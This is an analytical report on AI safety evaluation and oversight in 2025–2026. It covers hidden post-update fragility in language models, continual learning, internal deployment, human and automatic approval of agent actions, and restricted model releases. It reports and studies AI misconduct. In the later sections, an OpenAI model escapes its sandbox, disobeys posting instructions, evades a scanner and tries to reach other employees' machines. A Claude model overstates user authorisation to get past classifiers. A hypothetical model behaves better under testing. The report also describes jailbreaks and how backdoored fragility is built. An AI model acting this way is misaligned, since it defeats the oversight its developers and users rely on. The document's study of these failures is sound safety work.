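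Their setting begins with a set O of forbidden pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is a response that the model must not give. One pair might be a request for help with building a bomb and an answer containing usable instructions. A model is statically aligned if it never gives the response y to the input x for any pair in the set. Somebody then updates it on a dataset V with one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the model's error:

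θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

Here θ is the old weights, θ₊ is the new weights, L is the error on the data, and α is the step size. The model is robustly aligned if it still avoids every forbidden pair after this single step, for any α. This is a modest requirement because ordinary fine-tuning takes many steps.

The theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, under mild technical conditions. It states that a statically aligned model need not be robustly aligned, and that no black-box evaluation, which examines only inputs and outputs, can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited questions. The update data can be entirely harmless and unrelated to the forbidden pairs.

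The proof uses the fact that networks with different weights can behave identically. In an invented example, a network multiplies its input x by one weight and then by a second. In version A both weights are 1, and in version B they are 10 and 0.1. Both versions return x unchanged, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Training affects them differently, because the adjustment to each weight depends on the size of the other. Suppose one training step on some example reduces each weight by 0.01 times the other weight.

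| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the update | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output before the update | x | x |
| Weights after the update | 0.99 and 0.99 | 9.999 and 0 |
| Output after the update | about 0.98x | 0 |

The update barely affects version A, but version B now returns zero for every input.

Bakman and colleagues do this by writing the last layer of a network as a product W₂W₁, then replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is an invertible matrix. A and A⁻¹ cancel, so every response stays the same, but A still affects how the weights change during training. They choose A so that one training step on V makes the model give a particular forbidden response. This is possible because large networks have many more weights than they need for the behaviour that testers see. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden responses hidden this way can be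 arbitrarily large and can grow in proportion to the number of spare weights.

To find out whether real language models could hide behaviour like this, the researchers made fragile versions of two small ones, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained the models to behave well at first, but badly after one further training step on 32 harmless examples of instructions and answers. They did this for harmful requests, for honesty on trivia questions, and for facts about fictitious authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table gives results before and after the step.

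| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Score on "forgotten" facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5% → 97.3% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0 → 0 |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4% → 8.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0 → 1 |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2% → 80.9% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 0.125 → 0.15 |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8% → 4.4% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0 → 1 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral gave more safe responses to this set of requests than the ordinary Mistral did. Anyone choosing between them by that score would have picked the model that failed after the update.

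The fragile models had been prepared for particular data, but other examples from the same collection also set off the bad behaviour, and so, in most cases, did examples from a different collection of instructions. School mathematics problems mostly did not. After a step on those, the fragile Llama still gave safe responses to 92.3% of the harmful requests. A step ten times smaller also failed to produce the effect. In a separate experiment, the number of random sequences a model could conceal until an update rose roughly in line with the number of trainable weights.

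These results do not show that typical updates are this dangerous, because the researchers built the fragile models on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training commonly produces similar ones. The ordinary models changed little after the same single steps. That is mildly reassuring, but testing one step on two small models provides limited evidence about weeks of fine-tuning on a large one. Bakman and colleagues think milder forms of this fragility, such as failure after several harmless updates, may occur naturally, but they leave open how often.

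The experiments also don't fully match the theorem, which concerns models that respond identically to every input. The fragile models only resembled normal ones on the benchmarks, so a thorough enough test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that anyone building such a model could train it on the questions from any known benchmark. This is a good reason to keep some test questions secret, especially when the buyer does not trust the model's supplier.

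The theorem limits what a test can predict about later versions of a model, but it does not prevent anyone from testing a new version once it exists. For example, a customer who fine-tunes a model can repeat the safety tests on the result.

### Models that learn while people use them

Repeating the tests after every update becomes difficult in continual learning, where a model's weights keep changing during use in response to what its users do. The Oxford essay argues that safety evaluations of such a model go out of date, because current evaluations depend on developers freezing the weights between testing and use.

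The essay's example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malicious software. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Many people who object to its refusals turn out to have honest purposes, so it learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of safety tests and to be more careful during tests than at other times. Nobody has attacked CodeBot, but new learning can overwrite its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else it knows.

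GPT-4o is a partial precedent for CodeBot's weaker refusals. It became too agreeable after OpenAI trained it on users' approval. OpenAI had kept an earlier version it could go back to. The developer of a continually learning model could also keep old copies, but restoring one would discard everything useful the model had learned since.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay proposes drift bounds as a remedy, which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version evaluators tested. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The essay also suggests logging what a model learns, separating the parts that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that change, and giving regulators a continuous view of the model's behaviour. The essay acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed, and it does not specify how to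 measure the distance.

The distance between the old weights and the new ones can be a badly misleading measure of how much a model's output has changed. In the two-weight network above, replacing version A with version B changes the weights a great deal but leaves the output the same, while the step that ruins version B moves its weights by only about 0.1.

Measuring behaviour is more promising. CodeBot's developer could put the same 500 dangerous requests to a frozen copy every night. Using a copy would also address a worry raised in the essay, that a model tested continuously might learn to pass the tests. If CodeBot had refused 98% of the requests at release, a drop to 95% would mean 25 failures instead of 10, which is unlikely to be chance. Rare failures are harder to track. If the model fails on 0.03% of requests, the nightly test will produce a failure about once a week. If that rate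 tripled, the test would still produce fewer than one failure every two nights, and the developer might take weeks to notice the change.

The essay expresses hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will eventually help. If researchers knew which internal features make a model refuse, they could check after each update whether those features were intact, and perhaps detect damage before the behaviour changed. The theorem in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* does not rule this out, because it applies only to tests of a model's responses. However, existing methods describe a model whose weights are fixed, and nobody has mature tools for tracking features as a model learns.

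In January 2026 the author wrote that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models and was still "pretty far" off by the standards of AI timelines. Public evidence from later that year is consistent with this. OpenAI was still publishing system cards for numbered versions such as GPT-6.2, and Qiu's survey, updated in August, describes deployed systems as taking in current information through memory, retrieval and tools. A model's weights could still change between numbered releases, and according to the ICML audit, outsiders generally have no way to check.

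Some smaller models are already closer to CodeBot. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, said it was training the model that suggests a programmer's next edit on data about which suggestions people accepted or rejected. It released new versions several times a day. Each version is fixed while people use it, but testers would have a few hours at most before the next one arrived.

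## From supervised steps to unattended work, January 2025 to July 2026

A company's own staff usually get a new model weeks or months before its public release, so safety tests that finish just before the release come too late to cover that period. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this argument in January 2025, although METR's earlier work had concentrated on tests before release.

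### The case against waiting for release

A powerful AI model can harm outsiders while only its developer has it. Thieves may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or an agent may pursue a goal that nobody gave it and sabotage the company's research. An agent might do this even during training. Crash tests for cars and choking-hazard checks for toys, by contrast, can wait until just before the sale because the main danger is to the customer. METR compares AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which have to take precautions long before anyone uses their work.

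A developer can end some of these risks by switching the model off, but the weights can be stolen for as long as the developer stores them. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and not to train one that their safeguards couldn't handle. At a minimum, METR says they should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It says they should also secure the weights, monitor how staff and agents use the model, disclose dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers.

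A test of the public product may also cover a different system from the one staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal agent may be able to change the company's code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, and staff may be able to rewrite its standing instructions.

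One practical reason to keep release as the main checkpoint is that it happens on a particular day and everyone can see it. A model inside a company may move from experiment to daily use without any such event. Small changes can also add up faster inside a company, as Kwon and Casper point out, because staff may fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools every day. California's law refers to using a model "extensively" inside the company but doesn't define the word. A strict definition could burden ordinary research, because testing a model and working with it are often the same activity.

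Release also exposes a model to many outside users, some of them hostile, and lets outsiders report what goes wrong. METR agrees that testing before release is necessary but says it is not enough. The difficulty of defining internal deployment is a weak reason to have no earlier checkpoint, since a company can choose an event it can observe, such as the first day staff outside the research team can give the model tools.

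Three months after METR's article, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. By February 2026 Anthropic was doing part of what METR had asked for. Before it let staff use Claude Mythos Preview in agentic tools, it set aside 24 hours to look for signs that the model pursued goals its developers did not intend. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the model's system card, a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel and found no coherent goals of that kind. The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which Anthropic found only by monitoring internal use afterwards. A longer review might have done better, but the result supports METR's view that companies need to monitor internal use as well as test earlier.

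### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview system card* says the model proved so reliable that staff began using it broadly, often giving it more access and interacting with it less often than with earlier models. In the rare cases when it failed, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Any evidence of reliability that Anthropic gathered under closer supervision was weaker evidence that the model would be reliable when people checked on it less.

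Customers have also been giving agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. A "turn" in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

| Measure | Earlier, or new users | Later, or experienced users |
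|---|---|---|
| Length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes, late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, early January 2026 |
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | About 20%, under 50 sessions of experience | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, around 10 sessions of experience | About 9% |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4, August 2025 | 3.3, December 2025 |

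Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. An evaluation with one-minute tasks would represent the typical turn well throughout this period, but would provide little information about the longest ones, where an unnoticed mistake has the most time to spread.

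Anthropic also estimated how often people were involved when other companies' software used its models. People had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude made these estimates and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so both percentages are upper limits. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million.

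### What an approval prompt is worth

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because if 98% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them. Telling careful reviewers from careless ones requires seeing how they respond to dangerous commands.

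Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers as they worked on coding tasks in an environment made for the study. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

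Let a be the share of dangerous actions that a person sees in advance, and d the share of those that the person rejects. The share of dangerous actions that the approval step stops is then

s = a × d

In a test where attentive reviewers see every request and reject nine in ten dangerous ones, s is 90%. In real use, 25% of Claude Code sessions began with permission requests switched off. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, and users are as attentive as Anthropic's testers, s is 0.75 × 0.136, or about 10%. About 90% of dangerous actions would then get through, compared with 10% in the test. After 50 requests, s is 0.75 × 0.05, or less than 4%. This can happen without any change in the model, as with the invented office agent whose reviewers came to read only a tenth of its runs.

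The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a live database. They also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 programmers who use coding agents, is consistent with this. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other programmers, which was not a significant difference. Careful code review is little help against an agent that deletes data or reads a password, because the finished code may show no trace of either.

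The programmers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample was not meant to be representative, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

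Fatigue is one likely cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. Unclear requests are another problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not its contents.

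Users may look more closely when they have something they can judge. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, though many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety. Wu and colleagues found that programmers who inspected line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action. An evaluation of an approval step should therefore use the real requests, at the rate users receive them, and place the dangerous one late in the session.

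### Interrupting instead of approving

Oversight does not necessarily fall when users approve fewer actions. A beginner who approves every command has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user may let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions, from 5% of turns to about 9%, as a sign of this change. This is plausible, because someone who watches an agent's progress may well notice more than someone who clicks through 200 requests.

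But many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 32% of cases users wanted to supply missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The rate is also measured per turn. If experienced users' turns last twice as long as new users' turns, a 9% rate means slightly fewer interruptions per minute than the new users' 5%.

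Wu and colleagues found no sign that programmers who gave agents more freedom compensated in other ways. Greater autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons. It was not associated with significantly more use of safeguards, such as restricted access, in any of 110 comparisons. However, the survey did not measure how often people interrupted agents, and 57% of respondents watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, so Anthropic's interpretation could still be right.

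Interruption protects best against harm that builds up slowly. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but cannot take back an email it has sent to a customer. Researchers could measure this protection much as Anthropic measured approvals, by having an agent visibly start doing something it shouldn't and timing how long users take to stop it.

### Automatic reviewers and persistent agents

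AI companies have also begun to use a second model to approve actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs approval to do anything outside it. In a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The second model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, compared with the 720 stops that manual approval would have required.

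This reviewer approves about 99% of requests, a higher rate than Claude Code's users did, yet it refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's staff had wanted, it blocked 83%. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

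Repeated attempts make such a check less effective, just as a long conversation gives a model more chances to fail. An agent with a 17% chance of getting an unwanted action past the check would succeed at least once 43% of the time in three independent attempts, and 98% of the time in twenty. Real attempts are not independent, since a check that has refused an action will probably refuse a near copy of it. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

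### OpenAI's long-running model

At about this time, some OpenAI staff were using an unreleased model the company had built to work alone for very long periods. In May, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that the model often looked for a way round the limits of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they reached them.

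One failure occurred when OpenAI gave the model a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the result. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

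OpenAI could stop its model and quickly closed the submission, but it could not retract what other contestants had already seen. Six later record-breaking entries cited the submission, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing.

In another case, the model was trying to solve a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to obtain them. When an automatic scanner blocked the attempt, the model changed its approach to get past the scanner and openly explained this to the user and in its reasoning.

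OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this behaviour. The sandbox had also looked stronger than it was, because older models stopped at barriers and none had spent an hour searching it for weaknesses. The company also could not rely on checking each action separately, since a series of acceptable steps can have an unacceptable result. For example, an assistant might copy a customer list into a shared folder to prepare a sales report, and later give an outside partner access to the folder to check a figure. Each step might pass when checked alone, although together they let the partner see the customer list.

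### Monitoring whole trajectories

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It wanted the evaluation tasks to resemble real use in kind and length, and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to remember them for longer. Staff got better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

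OpenAI also built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. The user is then approving requests again, so frequent false alarms could lead to the same habit of clicking through them. Anthropic's automatic check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in its staff's ordinary work. At that rate, a run of 500 harmless actions would include two false alarms on average. OpenAI made its first monitor cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less, but did not publish a false-alarm rate.

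According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI had examined tens of millions of trajectories from its internal coding agents over five months earlier in 2026 and found none at the highest level of severity. About 1,000 conversations led to moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. This was good evidence about the agents in use at the time, but it could not show how a more persistent model would behave.

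Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the long-running model with the new safeguards in a small set of internal situations where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated every action they missed as low severity. In one of these, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. If OpenAI based the low rating on the outcome, luck made the safeguards look more effective than they were.

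OpenAI acknowledges that the model might not repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, because its choices are partly random and the reconstruction of each situation was imperfect. Good behaviour in one replay could therefore be due to chance or to a missing detail. OpenAI could reduce the role of chance by replaying each situation many times, with and without the new safeguards, though this would not correct a poor reconstruction.

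The sample was also small, and OpenAI did not give its size. Even if the safeguards had caught all 30 of 30 serious actions, they might miss up to about 10% in future, by the rule of three. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these same incidents, so the replay could only show that they worked on known failures. OpenAI restored limited access, and by 20 July it had observed no serious circumvention in several weeks of further use.

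### Whether fixing each failure is enough

OpenAI uses this episode to argue for iterative deployment, which means giving a model to a few people, watching what it does, correcting problems and only then expanding access. No fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so some failures will appear only in use, and it is better to find them while access is limited and the company can still stop the model. The July account and the experience with Mythos Preview both support this, because in each case monitored internal use exposed behaviour that earlier tests had missed.

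Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour. He accepts that iterative deployment can work if a developer uses each failure to find and correct the underlying problem. He objects that OpenAI seemed to be patching individual failures in a model that would still break its restrictions to finish a task. As models become more capable, they will find unanticipated ways round the monitor.

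He had hoped to read that the model now rarely attempted such actions, but OpenAI mainly reported that its safeguards caught more of them. He doubts that forgetting explains much, and the model's own account supports him, because it identified the scanner as an obstacle and described avoiding it. He also points out that OpenAI may have learned of these escapes because the model did not hide them. A model that left its sandbox for some other reason might not have disclosed it.

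OpenAI did change the model as well as its surroundings, and gave the training on instructions as only one example of that work. Mowshowitz suggests that frequent failures of this kind might warrant abandoning the training run and starting again, but he admits that this standard is unreasonably high at present. Neither opposes gradual deployment, but they disagree about how much a developer must correct in the model itself before letting people use it again.

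The number of unauthorised actions a model attempts would be the most useful evidence. If a model attempts 20 in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses half, 10 get through. The developer can reduce this to two by improving the monitor until it misses only a tenth of the attempts, or by training the model until it makes only four. The first approach depends entirely on the monitor, so if the next model learns to evade it half the time, 10 actions get through again. Under the second approach, the model would have to make five times as many attempts for 10 to get through. OpenAI has not published the figures that would show which approach is closer to what it achieved.

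OpenAI's position would be stronger if attempts also became rarer in situations that it had not used in its new tests or training. Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, shows how to test whether a fix extends to new cases. According to Anthropic, Apollo shared attacks that had got past the automatic check in Claude Code, and Anthropic strengthened the check. Apollo then tried attacks that it had kept secret. The strengthened check caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. So some fixes do carry over to new cases, although this test involved a classifier facing artificial attacks, not a model's own inclinations.

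Mowshowitz's position would be stronger if the same tendency reappeared in a new form after each fix. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face a week before the July account appeared. In September, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that internal monitoring had caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. It sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorised, which is less candid than telling the user about the scanner. These were different models from different companies, so they do not show one model becoming more deceptive after a fix. Supporters of iterative deployment would also have hoped for monitoring to catch such cases, as it did with Mythos.

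A drop in alerts could mean that the model was making fewer attempts or that it had learned to hide them. Mowshowitz mentions the second possibility as a danger in connection with further training. To find out which had happened, a developer could have people read a random sample of the trajectories that raised no alert.

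## Restricted release and safeguards assumed to be on, 2026

While Anthropic's staff were giving Claude Mythos Preview more freedom, the company kept the model from almost everyone else. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan a general release. It relied on two conditions when deploying its strongest models that year. Only people it had approved could use the least restricted versions, and classifiers checked everyone else's use. Both conditions failed for some users, and Anthropic found out weeks or months later.

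### Who could use Mythos Preview

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, describes the release, which Anthropic called Project Glasswing. Large companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase could use the model to find weaknesses in software, as could roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use the same ability, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. According to hugobowne's online notes on the system card, this concern led Anthropic to restrict access, although its scaling policy did not require the restriction.

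On the same day, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed whether the model's own actions might make serious harm more likely. It did not cover deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic also left out any route to harm that depended on outsiders using the model, because so few of them had it. The six remaining routes included the model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company.

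The update assumed that Anthropic used the model heavily in research, training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could not manage access permissions, but it could take most of the harmful actions being considered, so Anthropic did not rely on limited access to rule out any of the six routes. The analysis would therefore become incomplete if many more outsiders got a similar model. That had happened by August, and Anthropic's Risk Report that month covered eight routes, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists. The two missing from the April update were undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments.

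### The uninvited users

A few people in a private online forum had access to Mythos Preview from the day it was announced, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April and based on documents and an anonymous source. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that one member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model continuously and still had access, but reportedly had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

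Anthropic's August report may describe the same incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts that an outside tip in April led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody had taken the weights or reached customer data.

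Anthropic had approved a list of organisations, but it had not kept the model to the people on that list. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Suppose 3,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

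1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a restricted release needs a check on who is actually using the model. For instance, Anthropic could compare every account that uses the model with its approved list and investigate any that aren't on it.

Lindner also concluded that China must already have obtained the model. That goes far beyond the evidence, which concerns a group that included a contractor. The restriction still kept Mythos Preview from nearly everyone who might have misused it, and because the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, the company could cut off the group's access.

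### One model under two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released another model in two configurations. According to their shared system card, Claude Fable 5, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that block dangerous work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Only a small number of trusted Glasswing partners received Mythos 5.

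Tests of the underlying model without classifiers apply to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but tests of Fable 5's additional safeguards apply only to Fable 5. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to bypass those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. This was good evidence about Fable 5, but the safety of Mythos 5 depended much more on who had access to it.

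When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 as a product therefore includes a second model, and evaluators need to know how it handles the blocked requests.

### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either configuration. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it complied by switching off both for everyone. It disagreed that the models were too dangerous to keep in use.

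The order gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had an interest in making the finding look minor.

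Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It had warned at launch that people would probably find narrow ways past the safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one such finding justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release anything.

The government arguably had good reason to be cautious. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5, and on 12 June nobody outside Anthropic could be sure how far the technique extended. Comparing Fable 5's output with that of weaker models shows that this particular output added little danger, but not that the safeguards would stop a more serious request. This uncertainty justified urgent testing and perhaps a short pause, but it was a weaker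 justification for an order based on nationality, since an American could use the same technique.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day, on terms that Bove (2026) called a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

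Anthropic did not need to repeat all its tests before Fable 5 returned, because it had changed a classifier and not the model.

| Evidence from the June launch | Whether it still applied on 1 July |
|---|---|
| What the model can do without classifiers | Yes |
| Attempts to get past the safeguards | In part, because the new classifier could have different weaknesses |
| Whether the technique in Amazon's report works | No. A new test found that the classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases |
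| How often the classifiers block harmless requests | No. They now did so more often in routine coding |

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a technique takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. If the companies and the government agreed on the scale in advance, a high score could trigger a reassessment, and a low one would give less cause for an emergency order. But the first score compares a model with what is already available, so a series of small steps could each score low and still add up to a dangerous increase. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models has the same problem.

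### Loosening the biology classifier

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use the model for other work while Anthropic developed a more precise classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the new classifier, which the company announced on 7 August. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. After the change, Fable 5 could explain a patient's laboratory results, but it still passed questions about virology and toxicology to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

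In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 handed over about 85% fewer biology requests after the update. This measures convenience, not safety, since a classifier that let harmful requests through could achieve the same reduction. The safety evidence comes from Anthropic's separate check, which found that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad purposes). The June tests could not provide this evidence because they covered a much broader filter.

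In September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The new model's knowledge of biology needed new tests. Earlier results for the classifier could apply to the new model only if the classifier recognised Fable 5.1's dangerous answers as reliably as Fable 5's.

### 133 million exchanges without classifiers

A classifier also has to be running on the traffic it is meant to screen. Anthropic introduced its blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's account of the August report, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms, most of them could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

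The cause was a configuration setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use. On the contractor platforms, it stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from recording what they would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received no alerts from this traffic, as if every conversation had been harmless.

Anthropic had said that it manually vetted users whom it exempted from the classifiers, including checking whether their organisation was legitimate and how it protected information. The contractors were exempt in practice, but outside companies had vetted them. Anthropic admitted that many of these companies could not have screened out people seeking biological weapons, even of known kinds.

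Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report missed the gap because the company "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", meaning a place where misuse could happen, and so had no reason to check whether the classifiers were running there. Anthropic has since raised that report's estimate of the risk. *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's summary of April's system card for Mythos Preview, lists control over exemptions among the protections against biological misuse.

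The absence of alerts could have revealed the problem. When Anthropic later searched the conversations, it found 1,197 high-risk transcripts, or about 109 a month, many of them from people deliberately testing the model with dangerous questions. The original classifiers would not have flagged exactly the same transcripts, but eleven months without any flags would have been very suspicious. A monthly count of flags from each platform would have been an easy assumption indicator. A better one would be a harmless test message that the classifiers should block, sent through every platform each day.

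### What the search could establish

Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations and used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models' weaknesses. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

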